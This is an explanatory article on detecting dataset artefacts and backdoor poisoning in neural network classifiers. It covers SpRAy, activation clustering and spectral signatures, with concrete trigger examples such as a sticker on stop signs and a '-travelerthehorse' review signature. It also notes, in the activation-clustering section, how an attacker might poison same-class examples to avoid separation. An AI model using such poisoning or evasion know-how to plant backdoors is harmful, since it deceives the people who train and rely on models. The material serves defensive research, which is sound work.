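Anders and colleagues used a version of ImageNet with 1,000 classes and more than a million photographs. They examined VGG-16, a widely used network from 2014, and ranked the classes by how clearly each class's heatmaps separated into clusters.

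They first tried this separability score on a problem with a known answer. They made ten datasets, one for each digit from 0 to 9, by colouring about 20% of that digit's training pictures and leaving all the others white. They trained one network on each dataset, then coloured every picture in the validation set, which was kept out of training. A network that had learned to use the colour would tend to give the same answer for every picture.

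For the digits 0, 3, 6, 7 and 9, accuracy fell below 30% and the separability score was high, as it should be. The score missed the artefact for the digit 8, where it was close to zero even though the network often misclassified coloured digits as an 8. For the digit 1, the score was high although the colour caused comparatively little confusion. The score detected most of the planted artefacts, but under conditions much simpler than those in ImageNet.

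To check the ranking on ImageNet, Anders and colleagues inspected 103 classes by hand: the 20 with the highest scores, the 20 with the lowest and 63 chosen at random. Among the top 20, the classes that seemed to have an artefact ranked above the others. In the other two groups, artefacts turned up only occasionally and the order was essentially random. A high score is therefore a good reason to inspect a class, but a class with a low score may still contain artefacts. The researchers acknowledge that their hand labelling of artefacts was subjective. The labels also recorded artefacts that a person could see, whether or not the network used them.

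"Laptop" had a strikingly high score. One of its clusters contained almost the same picture again and again, a computer-generated laptop lid seen from one angle on a white background, with different patterns printed on it. Other classes had artefacts of several kinds:

- In "carton", many photographs had a watermark in Chinese characters across the centre, and some had another in Latin letters at the lower right.
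- In "garbage truck", one cluster shared a watermark in the lower left corner.
- In "stole", a kind of shawl, the relevance in one cluster was on the heads of the mannequins wearing it. Another group of pictures had rounded corners.
- In "mountain bike", a cluster shared a grey border and a watermark.
- In "jigsaw puzzle", the artefact was the pattern of cuts between the pieces.

A person still has to inspect the clusters, as the class "swimming trunks" shows. Anders and colleagues divided its heatmaps into 32 clusters and ranked them by how much each added to the separability score. The top two contained good pictures of swimming trunks. The third contained bare male torsos, which often appear with swimming trunks but shouldn't count as evidence for them. Automatically deleting the top-ranked cluster would have removed good examples and kept the torso artefact.

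### Did the network use the artefacts?

Ordinary test accuracy can't show whether a network has stopped using the Chinese watermark, and a network that has stopped might even score slightly lower on "carton". Anders and colleagues therefore added the watermark to every validation photograph from 100 classes. If a network treats the watermark as evidence for "carton", it should make more mistakes on photographs of other classes. They compared a network trained further on the normal photographs with one to which they had applied their correction method.

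The method, called class artifact compensation, has two versions. The first adds the artefact to training pictures of other classes and trains the network further, so that the artefact no longer points to one class. The second keeps the network's weights fixed and fits a linear classifier that separates the hidden activations of pictures with the artefact from those without it, which gives a unit vector v. An extra step in the network then replaces each activation vector x with (I − vvᵀ)x + vvᵀz, where I is the identity matrix and z is the average activation vector for pictures without the artefact. This gives all pictures the same value along v and changes nothing in the directions perpendicular to it. The second version is much faster, but the network can't learn a better feature to replace the one it has lost, and the step also suppresses any legitimate features that v captures.

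The results of the first version varied widely between artefacts:

| Artefact added to every photograph | Result |
|---|---|
| Jigsaw cuts | Accuracy collapsed without the correction and returned to about 50% with it |
| Chinese watermark from "carton" | The corrected network did clearly better |
| Mannequin head from "stole" | The corrected network did slightly better |
| Watermark from "garbage truck" | Little effect on either network |
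| Latin watermark from "carton" | Weak effect, and no visible gain from the correction |
| Rounded corners from "stole" | Little effect on either network |

The bottom half of the table shows that a distinct cluster and a bright patch in the heatmap did not guarantee a large effect on the predictions. SpRAy had found a garbage truck cluster with high relevance on the watermark, yet adding that watermark to other photographs hardly affected the network. Anders and colleagues call this result somewhat surprising. For the Latin watermark, they suggest that cropping during training may have removed that corner of the picture most of the time.

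The jigsaw result is the most dramatic but perhaps the least convincing, because a person would probably also call a photograph covered in puzzle cuts a jigsaw puzzle. Anders and colleagues note that in many pictures the cuts are the only thing that defines the class. The Chinese watermark is a better example because it has nothing to do with cartons.

They also tested some artefacts inside the network by adding the direction v to the hidden activations of every picture. Adding the mannequin direction lowered the average score for the correct class from 0.91 to 0.48, on a scale where the largest score for each picture is 1, and raised the score for "stole" from 0.11 to 0.53. The second version of the correction brought the two scores back to 0.87 and 0.11.

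Some recovery was almost certain, because the researchers had added and removed the same direction. The rise in the "stole" score shows that v represents something specific to stoles, but not necessarily the mannequin. Anders and colleagues saw this problem and made heatmaps of the linear classifier that had produced v. In the layer used for these figures, the heatmaps highlighted the stole as well as the head. In a later layer, they highlighted the head almost exclusively. The figures therefore probably combine the effects of the artefact and a legitimate feature.

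Anders and colleagues also used the second version on photographs of skin lesions, where coloured plasters appeared in only one class, a harmless one, and on photographs of faces, where shirt collars were common among men. Other researchers had already described biases in both datasets, so these experiments mainly test the correction. The collar direction also captured uncovered ears, and the correction worked less reliably on photographs of women.

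### How far the carton watermark spread

Later studies support the finding about the Chinese watermark. *Disentangled Explanations of Neural Network Predictions by Finding Relevant Subspaces* (2022) splits the relevance in a hidden layer of VGG-16 into several parts, one of which captured the watermark. Subtracting the excess relevance in that part from the "carton" score reduced the network's reliance on the watermark when half of the test photographs carried it.

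In *Mark My Words*, Bykov, Müller and Höhne (2023) showed that the problem extended well beyond cartons. They pasted seven random Chinese characters into each of 998 ImageNet photographs and measured how well the score for each class separated the altered copies from the originals. They did this for 20 networks and repeated it with Latin letters, Hindi characters and digits. The classes that responded most to the other scripts were for things that naturally carry text, such as web sites and book jackets. The classes that responded most to Chinese characters included "monitor", "broom", "apron" and "safe" as well as "carton", and most of these have no special connection with writing. In GoogLeNet, a network from 2014, as many as 285 of the 1,000 class scores were sensitive to the Chinese characters.

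Bykov and colleagues could test every class quickly because they already knew what to paste into the photographs. SpRAy is useful earlier, before anyone has thought of watermarks. But it examines one class at a time, so finding the artefact in "carton" did not show how many other classes the artefact affected.

Newer image models can also learn to rely on watermarks. *SwordBench* (2026) reports that watermark text sharply lowers accuracy for some classes in classifiers built on CLIP and SigLIP, two models trained on images paired with text. DINOv2, which was trained on images alone, was less affected. But the researchers added watermarks to the training images to make the classifiers more sensitive to them, so the result doesn't show how often this reliance develops by accident.

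## How does activation clustering find backdoored training examples?

Unlike SpRAy, activation clustering looks for examples that an attacker planted, and it groups hidden activations instead of heatmaps. It is also simpler because it always uses two clusters, so it needs no network of links or eigengap.

Chen and colleagues designed activation clustering for a defender who has no data known to be clean. Some earlier defences needed a large trusted set, which for handwritten digits meant 10,000 to 60,000 pictures that somebody had already checked.

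They tested the method on three datasets that they had poisoned themselves:

- MNIST is a collection of handwritten digits. The trigger was a small pattern of inverted pixels in the bottom right corner, and each poisoned digit got the label of the next one up, so a 3 became a "4" and a 9 became a "0".
- LISA is a set of video frames filmed from a moving car. They cut out the traffic signs and sorted them into five classes. The trigger was an image like a Post-it note near the bottom of a stop sign, with the label "speed limit".
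- Rotten Tomatoes is a set of short film reviews, each positive or negative. The trigger was the signature "-travelerthehorse" at the end of a positive review, with the label "negative".

### From activations to two clusters

The procedure has five steps:

1. Train a network on all the data, including any poisoned examples.
2. Run every training example through the finished network and record the activations of the last hidden layer.
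3. Separate the activation vectors by label.
4. For each label, reduce every vector to 10 numbers.
5. Split each label's vectors into two clusters using k-means.

In the written algorithm, step 3 uses the label the network predicts, not the label in the dataset. This makes little difference if the backdoor works, because the network then predicts the attacker's label for the poisoned examples anyway.

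On MNIST, Chen and colleagues got better results from the last hidden layer alone than from several layers together. They suggest that early layers respond to low-level features, which have little to do with poisoning and may only add noise.

Step 4 reduces the number of dimensions, which is needed because k-means relies entirely on distances, and these become less informative as the number of dimensions grows. With thousands of activations per example, the nearest and farthest points can be almost equally far away. Chen and colleagues used independent component analysis (ICA), which looks for directions where an example's position along one reveals as little as possible about its position along the others. The results were about the same with 6, 10 or 14 components.

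ICA worked better than the more common principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions of greatest variance. Chen and colleagues don't explain why, but scale is one possible reason. ICA software usually rescales the components to have equal variance. K-means tries to minimise the total squared distance between the points and their cluster centres. Cutting a bell-shaped component in half removes about 64% of its variance. If a component has only two values, one for clean examples and one for poisoned ones, separating them removes all of it. When the components have equal variance, separating clean from poisoned examples is therefore the better split, even if the poisoned group is small. Without the rescaling, k-means might instead split the digits by a harmless property that varies a lot, such as their slant.

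### How well the clusters matched the poisoned examples

When 10% of each MNIST class was poisoned, activation clustering correctly sorted 99.97% of the pictures into clean and poisoned. The results were almost the same when 15% or 33% of each class was poisoned.

For comparison, Chen and colleagues ran the same clustering on the raw pixels. It classified only 58.6% of the pictures correctly, while calling every picture clean would have been right for 90% of them. The F1 score is a better measure here because it is high only if most of the flagged examples are poisoned and most of the poisoned examples are flagged. It was 99.96% for the activations and 15.8% for the pixels. With 33% of each class poisoned, clustering the pixels worked much better, with an accuracy of 90.8% and an F1 score of 86.4%. So the pixels contain enough information to find many of the poisoned digits, but clustering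 finds them only when they make up a large share of the class.

On the traffic signs, the method separated clean and poisoned examples perfectly when 15% or 33% of a class was poisoned. Chen and colleagues have no result for lower rates because they couldn't plant a working backdoor with 10% or less of the target class poisoned. The method also separated the film reviews perfectly, with 10% of the negative class poisoned.

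These classes are fairly uniform, though, and k-means might split a class with natural subgroups along those subgroups instead of separating poisoned from clean examples. To test this, Chen and colleagues merged the digits 7, 8 and 9 into one class, "7+", and poisoned it with altered 6s. They also drew poisoned examples from several classes at once, to see whether k-means would separate the source classes from each other instead of from the clean data.

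| Target class | Poisoned examples made from | F1 score | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merged class 7+ | 6s | 99.78% | 99.93% |
| Merged class 7+ | 4s, 5s and 6s | 99.68% | 99.9% |
| Digit 0 | Merged class 7+ | 99.95% | 99.98% |
| Digit 0 | 7s, 8s and 9s | 99.9% | 99.97% |
| Warning signs | Stop signs and speed limit signs | 100% | 100% |

The last row is probably the hardest of the five cases, because the warning signs include pedestrian crossings, merging lanes, dips in the road and traffic lights. K-means still put all the poisoned signs in one cluster and all the real warning signs in the other.

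### Why two clusters prove nothing

All these accuracy figures come from classes that contained poisoned examples. A defender doesn't know which classes those are, and k-means splits the clean ones too. If we run k-means with k = 2 on the whole numbers from 1 to 6, it puts 1, 2 and 3 in one cluster and 4, 5 and 6 in the other, even though the gap between 3 and 4 is no wider than the other gaps.

Chen and colleagues therefore follow the split with a test of whether either cluster is poisoned, and they propose three.

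**Exclusionary reclassification.** The defender removes the suspect cluster, trains a new network on everything else, and uses it to classify the removed examples. Let l be the number of them that get the label they had in the dataset, and let p be the number that get the most common other label. The cluster counts as legitimate if

l / p > T

and as poisoned if the ratio is below T, where T is a threshold with a default value of 1. The new network has never seen the trigger with the attacker's label, so it should classify a stop sign with a sticker as a stop sign. The most common other label then also tells the defender which class the poisoned examples came from.

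This check only works if k-means puts nearly all the poisoned examples in the cluster that the defender removes. If many of them remain in the training set, the new network can learn the same backdoor. It would then give the removed examples the attacker's label, and the cluster would look legitimate.

Comparing the relative sizes of the two clusters takes almost no computation, unlike retraining. If 15% of a class is poisoned and k-means separates it well, the smaller cluster will contain about 15% of the class. Clean classes tend to split more evenly. If a defender assumes that an attacker can poison at most a certain share of a class, they can flag any cluster of that size or smaller.

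**Silhouette score.** This measures how well two clusters fit the data. For each example, let a be its average distance to the other members of its own cluster and b its average distance to the members of the other cluster. (With more than two clusters, b refers to the nearest other one.) Its silhouette is

s = (b − a) / max(a, b)

which lies between −1 and 1. According to Rousseeuw (1987), in *Silhouettes*, a value near 1 means that the example clearly belongs in its cluster, a value near 0 means that it lies between the two, and a value near −1 means that it is probably in the wrong one. The score of the whole split is the average over all the examples. If it is high, the defender treats the smaller cluster as poisoned, on the assumption that the attacker can't poison more than half of a class. Chen and colleagues suggest a threshold between 0.10 and 0.15 for defenders who have no clean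 data to compare with.

### How the three tests compared

Chen and colleagues applied all three tests to ten classes, each in a poisoned and a clean version. The poisoned share was 15% of the class for most of them, 30% for the warning signs and about 9% for the reviews. In each cell of this table, the first number is for the poisoned version and the second for the clean one:

| Class | l / p | Size of smaller cluster | Silhouette score |
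|---|---|---|---|
| Digit 0 | 0.01, 15.18 | 15%, 47% | 0.21, 0.08 |
| Digit 1 | 0, 8.92 | 15%, 42% | 0.33, 0.11 |
| Digit 2 | 0.01, 8.35 | 15%, 43% | 0.10, 0.08 |
| Digit 3 | 0.01, 6.49 | 15%, 44% | 0.21, 0.08 |
| Digit 4 | 0, 15.47 | 15%, 30% | 0.22, 0.09 |
| Digit 5 | 0, 9.4 | 15%, 37% | 0.16, 0.08 |
| Digits 7+ | 0.01, 23.74 | 15%, 30% | 0.15, 0.11 |
| Speed limit signs | 0.13, 3.54 | 15%, 37% | 0.13, 0.11 |
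| Warning signs | 0, 5.83 | 29%, 45% | 0.09, 0.09 |
| Negative reviews | 0.01, 315.5 | 9%, 44% | 0.30, 0.07 |

Exclusionary reclassification was clearly the best. The highest ratio for a poisoned cluster was 0.13 and the lowest for a clean one was 3.54, so the default threshold of 1 classified all twenty correctly. Some of the ratios don't quite match the percentages published next to them, but this hardly matters because the gap between poisoned and clean clusters is so wide.

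The ratio also works when the new network classifies poorly. For the clean digit 5, the network labeled only 57% of the removed pictures as 5s, perhaps because it no longer had training examples in that handwriting style. The errors were spread over several other digits, so the ratio was still 9.4. The drawback is that a dataset with 1,000 classes could require 1,000 rounds of training, one for each suspect cluster.

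Relative cluster size barely separated the poisoned classes from the clean ones. The smaller cluster held 29% of the examples in the poisoned warning-sign class and 30% in two of the clean classes. A cut-off of 29% would have sorted all twenty classes correctly, but only by one percentage point, and a defender could not have known to choose it.

The silhouette score did worst. The poisoned warning signs scored 0.09 and the poisoned 2s scored 0.10, while three clean classes scored 0.11. A threshold of 0.12 would have missed both poisoned classes. A threshold low enough to catch the warning signs would also have flagged five of the ten clean classes. Chen and colleagues write that a class consistently scored higher when poisoned than when clean, but the warning signs scored 0.09 whether poisoned or clean. K-means had separated the poisoned examples in this class perfectly, so a low score doesn't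 mean the split was bad.

A rough calculation helps explain this. Suppose the ten components all have the same variance, nine of them are bell-shaped, and clean and poisoned examples differ only on the tenth, where they don't overlap. The score is then about 0.18 if 15% of the class is poisoned and about 0.12 if 30% is. A clean class with ten bell-shaped components, cut in half, scores about 0.07. The scores are all low because the nine other components add distance within the clusters as well as between them. The score falls as the poisoned share grows because a larger group has to lie closer to the rest to give the same variance. This pattern fits the warning signs, which had the largest poisoned share in the table. The calculation doesn't explain the low score of the 2s.

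The right threshold also depends on the number of dimensions. The numbers from 1 to 6 have no real groups, but splitting them in half gives a score of 0.51, higher than any in the table. A high score also doesn't require a sizeable second group. In Rousseeuw's example, seven identical points and one distant outlier score 0.88. *Composite Silhouette* (Semoglou, Likas and Pavlopoulos, 2026) points out that the larger cluster dominates the average when the sizes are unequal. If 15% of a class is poisoned, 85% of the values in the average come from clean examples, although the defender mainly cares about the small cluster. Averaging within each cluster first would give both equal weight, but this can exaggerate the importance of a small, noisy group.

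### What happens with a fixed size limit

The size test is appealing in practice because it takes little computation. *Fusing Spectral Signatures and Activation Clustering for Backdoor Detection* (Tamang, 2026) tested a version that flags the smaller cluster if it contains at most 35% of its class. On chest X-rays, this version found more than 99% of the poisoned images on average at every poisoning rate, with no false alarms on clean data.

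The same limit failed on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes of equal size. With 10% of the whole dataset poisoned, the test flagged none of the 50,000 training pictures in any of five training runs, although the backdoor worked on 97.2% of triggered test pictures.

The likely reason is that a modest share of the dataset can be a large share of one class. If the target class makes up a share q of the dataset before the attack, and the attacker moves a share r of the dataset into it, the poisoned share of the class becomes r / (q + r). For CIFAR-10 with 10% of the dataset poisoned, this share is 0.10 / (0.10 + 0.10), or 50%, well above the 35% limit. With 5% poisoned, it is 33%, just under the limit, and the test found 96% of the poisoned pictures. For the X-rays, the poisoned share of the class never exceeded 28%. Tamang did not check whether k-means had separated the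 poisoned photographs in the failed case, so the limit may not be the only cause.

The limit didn't prevent false alarms on CIFAR-10 either. The test flagged about 3% of all the pictures in two of the five runs on clean data, and none in the other three. Tamang suggests that some of the trained networks may have developed natural subgroups within a class, but has not confirmed this.

Some software uses an even simpler rule. Chen and colleagues released their method in IBM's open-source Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, and the current documentation for its *art.defences.detector.poison* module includes an option that treats the smaller cluster as poisoned whatever its size. This rule marks a cluster as poisoned in every class. In the clean classes in the table above, it would flag between 30% and 47% of the examples, unless the defender then runs exclusionary reclassification, which the toolbox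 also offers. BackdoorBench, a benchmark for comparing defences, includes a version in *defense.ac* that reduces the activations with PCA instead of ICA. If a later study reports that activation clustering failed, the result may therefore depend on which version the researchers ran.

### Reading the film review clusters

A person can inspect the clusters before deleting or relabelling anything. For image data, Chen and colleagues made a mosaic of each cluster and averaged all its images. For the digit 0, one cluster's average looked like a 0 and the other's looked like a 9 with the trigger in the corner.

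Averaging doesn't work for reviews, so the researchers used latent Dirichlet allocation, a method that finds sets of words that tend to occur in the same texts. They first reduced the words to their stems and removed the most common ones. The negative class split into clusters of 4,798 and 479 reviews, so the smaller one held about 9% of the total.

| Cluster | Main words of its two topics |
|---|---|
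| 4,798 reviews | little, get, feel, stori, enough, minut; bad, good, stori, never, point, dull |
| 479 reviews | travelerthehors, good, fun, stori, feel; travelerthehors, funni, well, man, stori, ever |

The larger cluster contains words we would expect in bad reviews. In the smaller one, the trigger is the first word of both topics. The topics also include "good", "fun" and "funni", which are odd words to find in negative reviews. One review in this cluster reads "Best indie of the year, so far -travelerthehorse".

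The sizes also make sense. Hugging Face's *Dataset Card for "rotten_tomatoes"* lists 5,331 positive and 5,331 negative sentences. Ninety per cent of 5,331 is 4,798, so Chen and colleagues probably kept a tenth of the data for testing. They then poisoned 10% of the positive reviews, which would be 479 of the 4,798. The larger cluster is therefore exactly the size we'd expect if it contained all the real negative reviews and nothing else.

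The trigger was easy to spot because the same strange word appeared in every poisoned review. A trigger made of ordinary words might not stand out in a list like this. This matters for later work on text, such as *Detecting Stealthy Data Poisoning Attacks in AI Code Generators* (2025).

### Repairing the model

Once the defender has found the poisoned examples, they can delete them and train a new network, but Chen and colleagues propose a faster repair. They relabel the poisoned examples with their source class and continue training the existing network on those examples alone. A stop sign with a sticker on it is now labelled "stop", so the network learns to ignore the sticker.

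On MNIST, this repair took 14 epochs, or passes through the training examples, while training from scratch took 80. Each repair epoch was also shorter, because it covered only the relabelled pictures. If a third of the dataset was poisoned, the repair processed about one seventeenth as many pictures as training from scratch.

They tested the repair on a network trained with 33% poisoned data, using test pictures with and without the trigger. Before the repair, the error rate was between 31% and 36% for every digit, about what we would expect if a third of the test pictures had the trigger and the network got nearly all of those wrong. Afterwards, it was between 0% and 1.6%.

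For the repair, the defender needs to know the source class, which exclusionary reclassification provides. If the poisoned examples came from several classes, a single new label would be wrong for some of them, so the defender would have to relabel them individually.

### Why poisoned examples stay near their source class

The method works better on the mixed classes than one might expect. A 7 and an 8 look quite different, so k-means could easily have split the 7+ class by digit.

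Chen and colleagues explain this by what the network has to learn. A stop sign with a sticker is still mostly a stop sign, so its activations should resemble those of other stop signs. The network also has to tell ordinary stop signs from speed limit signs, or the backdoor would lower its accuracy and be noticed. Its activations for the two kinds of sign therefore have to differ, and those for the poisoned signs end up closer to those of the stop signs. Within the 7+ class, training doesn't reward the network for telling a 7 from an 8, so their activations don't need to differ as much.

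To support this, they plotted the activations of the 7+ class, poisoned with 4s, 5s and 6s, alongside those of clean 4s, 5s and 6s. The poisoned digits lay close to the clean digits from the same source classes, while the 7s, 8s and 9s were much less separated from one another. This fits the explanation, but the evidence is one plot of one network, showing only three dimensions of the activations.

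The explanation can't be complete. The output layer computes labels directly from these activations and labels the poisoned digits differently from the clean digits near them, so the trigger must change the activations enough to change the label. Gu and colleagues found groups of neurons that responded only to signs with the sticker, and such groups could account for that change.

If the explanation is right, k-means finds the poisoned signs largely because they are stop signs among speed limit signs, and only partly because of the sticker. Chen and colleagues saw no obvious way for an attacker to avoid this separation, but it depends on the poisoned examples coming from a different class. If an attacker added the trigger to real speed limit signs and kept their correct labels, the poisoned signs would have no source-class features to separate them from the other speed limit signs.

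## How do spectral signatures find backdoored examples without forming clusters?

Activation clustering uses k-means to split every class in two, so it needs a second test to decide whether either part is poisoned. In *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, Tran, Li and Mądry (2018) instead score each example by how far it lies from its class average in the direction in which the class varies most, then remove the examples with the highest scores. If the poisoned examples lie far enough from the clean ones, they cause much of that variation, and this effect is their spectral signature.

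As with activation clustering, the attacker can alter only the training data, but Tran and colleagues assume the attacker also knows the network's design and training method.

### One score per example

The defender trains a network on all the data and picks a hidden layer. For each label, they collect the activation vectors h₁, …, hₙ of the examples with that label and subtract their average, h̄, from each one. The resulting vectors form the rows of a matrix M.

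Now take any direction, written as a vector u of length 1. The product (hᵢ − h̄) · u gives the position of example i along that direction, measured from the class average. Squaring these positions and adding them up gives the total spread of the class along u. The top right singular vector of M, written v, is the direction with the largest total spread, and the top singular value is the square root of that total. PCA would find the same direction first. The score of example i is its own contribution to the total:

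τᵢ = ((hᵢ − h̄) · v)²

Suppose a class has five examples with two activations each. Four are clean, two at (0, 1) and two at (0, −1), and one is poisoned, at (5, 0). The class average is (1, 0). Relative to this average, the clean examples are at (−1, 1) and (−1, −1) and the poisoned one is at (4, 0). The squared distances add up to 4 × 1 + 16 = 20 along the first activation and 4 along the second, so v points along the first. Each clean example scores 1 and the poisoned one scores 16.

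The defender then deletes the 1.5ε highest-scoring examples of every class and trains a new network from scratch. The defender has to supply ε, an upper limit on the number of poisoned examples, but doesn't need to know the trigger or the target class.

### How far apart the two groups must be

Tran and colleagues prove that the scores separate clean from poisoned examples if the two groups are far enough apart. Here ε is the poisoned share of the class, which must be less than half. Let σ² be a limit on the variance of each group in every direction. In matrix terms, both covariance matrices are at most σ²I. The lemma requires the averages of the two groups to differ by at least

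√(6/ε) · σ

There is then a cut-off distance from the class average, measured along v, such that less than a fraction ε of the clean examples lie beyond it and less than a fraction ε of the poisoned examples lie within it. Removing the most extreme examples therefore removes nearly all the poisoned ones.

With 5% of the class poisoned, the required distance is about 11σ. With 1% poisoned, it is about 24.5σ. Rarer poison has to lie farther out because a small group adds little to the variance of the whole class. If Δ is the difference between the two averages, the covariance matrix of the class is

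Σ = (1 − ε) Σ_clean + ε Σ_poisoned + ε(1 − ε) ΔΔᵀ

The first two terms are the variation inside the groups, and the last comes from the distance between them.

To illustrate the proof with numbers, suppose σ is 1, ε is 5%, and the averages are √120, or about 10.95, apart. Along the line joining the averages, the last term contributes 0.05 × 0.95 × 120 = 5.7 to the variance. Since v is the direction of greatest variance, the class's variance along v must also be at least 5.7. Variation within the groups contributes at most 1, so the distance between the averages must contribute at least 4.7. This requires v to lie within 25 degrees of the line joining the averages, which means the averages are at least 9.9 apart along v.

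The last step uses Chebyshev's inequality, which implies that at most 5% of any distribution lies more than 4.47 standard deviations from its average. Along v, the class average is about 0.5 from the clean average and 9.4 from the poisoned one. A cut-off at a distance of about 5 from the class average therefore leaves at most 5% of the clean examples outside and at most 5% of the poisoned ones inside.

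Chebyshev's inequality has to hold for even the worst possible distribution. In a bell curve, fewer than one example in 100,000 lies that far from the average, so the scores can often separate groups that are much closer together than the lemma requires.

The lemma's guarantee is limited in other ways too. In the worst case, about as many clean examples as poisoned ones lie beyond the cut-off, so deleting everything beyond it would remove about 2ε of the class. The factor of 1.5 is a practical choice that the lemma doesn't justify. The lemma also applies to whole distributions, not samples. Tran and colleagues give a second version for samples, which requires a distance of √(10/ε) · σ and a class size of the order of d log n / ε, where d is the number of activations. For 4,096 activations, a class of 5,000 images and 5% poison, the required class size is roughly 700,000 images, ignoring an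 unspecified constant. The proof is a good explanation of why the method can work, but it doesn't guarantee that the method will work on a dataset of ordinary size.

### When the widest direction is the wrong one

If the clean examples in the class of five were at (0, 3) and (0, −3), the spread would be 36 along the second activation and 20 along the first, so v would now point along the second. The clean examples would score 9 each and the poisoned one would score 0, so the defender would delete the poisoned one last.

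This can easily happen in less artificial data. Suppose 5% of a class is poisoned, the two averages are 4 apart, and both groups have a variance of 1 along the line between them. The variance of the whole class along that line is

1 + 0.05 × 0.95 × 4² = 1.76

If the class has a variance of 3 in another direction, perhaps because the animals face different ways, v will point in that direction instead, and the scores will have nothing to do with the trigger. In a class of 5,000 clean and 250 poisoned images, deleting the 375 highest-scoring images would then remove about 18 of the poisoned ones, no more than deleting 375 at random.

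The poisoned examples are still easy to separate from the clean ones along the line between the two groups' averages. If both groups are bell-shaped, a dividing point halfway between the averages would put about 98% of each group on the correct side. The method fails only because it uses a different direction, the one with the most variance. For the line between the averages to exceed that direction's variance of 3, the averages would have to be about 6.5 apart with 5% poison and about 14 apart with 1%.

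The lemma doesn't contradict this, because σ² has to bound the variance in every direction, including the widest. Here σ² would be 3, and the required distance would be 19. Whether spectral signatures work in practice therefore depends on how strongly real networks separate poisoned examples compared with other variation within the class.

### Results on CIFAR-10

Tran and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10, where each class has 5,000 training images. They added 250 or 500 poisoned images to one class and trained a ResNet, a common deep network for images. The trigger was a single pixel, an X shape or an L shape, usually with a random colour and position. They also designed two triggers by hand. They put a grey pixel near the bottom right of aeroplane pictures and labelled those pictures "bird", and they put a brown pixel in the middle of car pictures and labelled those "cat". A person might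 mistake the grey pixel for cloud and the brown one for dirt.

The singular values of these two classes changed clearly when the poisoned images were included:

| Images in the class | Largest | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birds only | 1,194 | 1,116 | 968 |
| Birds and poisoned aeroplanes | 1,613 | 1,207 | 1,130 |
| Cats only | 1,017 | 892 | 878 |
| Cats and poisoned cars | 1,884 | 1,031 | 914 |

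In both classes, the second-largest value with poison is close to the largest value without it, and the third-largest with poison is close to the second-largest without it. We would expect this pattern if the poison had added one new direction at the top and moved the others down one place.

The published figures also allow a rough check of the lemma's condition. The aeroplanes moved the average of the bird class by 6.2. If there were 500 of them, which fits the other numbers, they made up one eleventh of the class, so their average was about 68 from the birds' average. In their widest direction, the birds had a standard deviation of about 17 (1,194 divided by the square root of 5,000). The two averages were therefore about 4 standard deviations apart, but the lemma requires about 8. The method still removed all but 7 of the 500 aeroplanes from the training set.

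The main results with 250 poisoned images are below, sorted by the backdoor's success before the removal. "Success" is the share of test images with the trigger that the network assigned to the target class. The last column gives the same share for a network trained only on clean data.

| Target class | Success before | Poisoned images left | Success after | Clean network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bird | 74.2% | 57 | 2.0% | 1.2% |
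| Cat | 83.3% | 24 | 0.2% | 0.1% |
| Frog | 88.8% | 10 | 0.1% | 0.3% |
| Dog | 89.8% | 7 | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Bird, second attack | 97.9% | 0 | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Cat, second attack | 98.6% | 0 | 8.3% | 8.0% |
| Deer | 99.3% | 0 | 1.1% | 1.0% |
| Horse | 99.8% | 0 | 1.0% | 0.8% |

The removal disabled the backdoor in all eight cases. In the second cat attack, the network still classified 8.3% of the attacked pictures as cats, but the clean network mistakes almost as many of them for cats, so this is not a remnant of the backdoor. Accuracy on ordinary test images stayed at about 92% to 93% throughout.

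Spectral signatures missed more poisoned images when the backdoor was weaker, probably because the activations that change the label also set the poisoned images apart. The 57 images left in the first row were too few to reinstall the backdoor, so the removal doesn't have to be complete.

The same test failed on raw pixels. To keep the trigger in one place, Tran and colleagues switched off the random flips and shifts they normally applied during training, but the signal was still too weak to detect. Chen and colleagues got a similar result when they ran k-means on the pixels of handwritten digits. A one-pixel trigger is small compared with the other differences between photographs. According to Tran and colleagues, training amplifies the trigger's signal because the trigger is a strong clue to the label.

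The choice of direction mattered as well. The clean and poisoned images overlapped substantially when scored by the length of their activation vectors or by their position along a random direction.

They also tested whether natural variation within a class could hide the signature, by merging cats and dogs into one class, "pets", and adding poisoned cars to it. In all eight runs the method removed every poisoned car, and the attack's success rate fell to 0.3% or less. This is encouraging, but cats and dogs look fairly alike, and a more varied class could be harder.

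### What the removal costs

The algorithm doesn't check whether a class is poisoned before deleting images from it. With a limit of 250 poisoned images, it deletes 375 from each of the ten classes, 3,750 in total. At most 250 of these are poisoned, so it deletes at least 3,500 clean images, about 7% of the dataset. With a limit of 500, it deletes at least 7,000 clean images. It would delete the same total number of images from a completely clean dataset, and the defender wouldn't learn that the dataset was clean.

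Deleting these images apparently does little harm on CIFAR-10, since test accuracy stays steady. But in a clean class, v is the direction in which the images vary most, so the least typical images get the highest scores and are deleted. If a dataset has rare but important cases, this might do more harm than the overall accuracy shows.

The defender also has to guess the limit. If it is too low, some poisoned examples will remain, and if it is too high, the defender unnecessarily deletes more clean data. Activation clustering has its own thresholds, but exclusionary reclassification can show that a class is not poisoned.

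### SPECTRE

Tran and colleagues described spectral signatures as a property of all known backdoor attacks. Hayase, Kong and colleagues (2021), in *SPECTRE*, found that the signature is often there but not in the direction of greatest spread. They used the same dataset and type of network, put a coloured pixel on pictures of trucks, and labelled them "deer". Both methods in this table deleted 1.5 times the true number of poisoned images:

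| Poisoned images | Success with no defence | Found by the original method | Success after | Found by SPECTRE | Success after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 94.2% | 471 | 0.4% | 500 | 0.0% |
| 250 | 89.0% | 103 | 88.0% | 249 | 0.1% |
| 125 | 62.7% | 0 | 83.4% | 122 | 0.0% |
| 62 | 33.1% | 0 | 51.9% | 59 | 0.0% |

In the last two rows, the original method deleted only clean deer images. This increased the poisoned share of the class, and the attack succeeded more often than with no defence. Each figure comes from a single training run, so some of the increase in attack success could be chance.

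The row for 250 images is hard to reconcile with the results of Tran and colleagues, whose method never left more than 57 of 250 poisoned images. The choice of classes may explain part of the difference. Hayase and colleagues repeated the 500-image attack with nine other pairs of classes, and the original method found between 195 and 491 of the poisoned images. It reduced the attack's success rate to below 5% for three pairs, but the rate stayed above 90% for three others. SPECTRE found at least 493 poisoned images every time, and the success rate never exceeded 7.2%.

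SPECTRE whitens the activations, rescaling them so that clean examples have the same variance in every direction. In the earlier example, the variance of 3 in one direction shrinks to 1, while the variance in the direction of the poison stays at 1.76 and becomes the largest.

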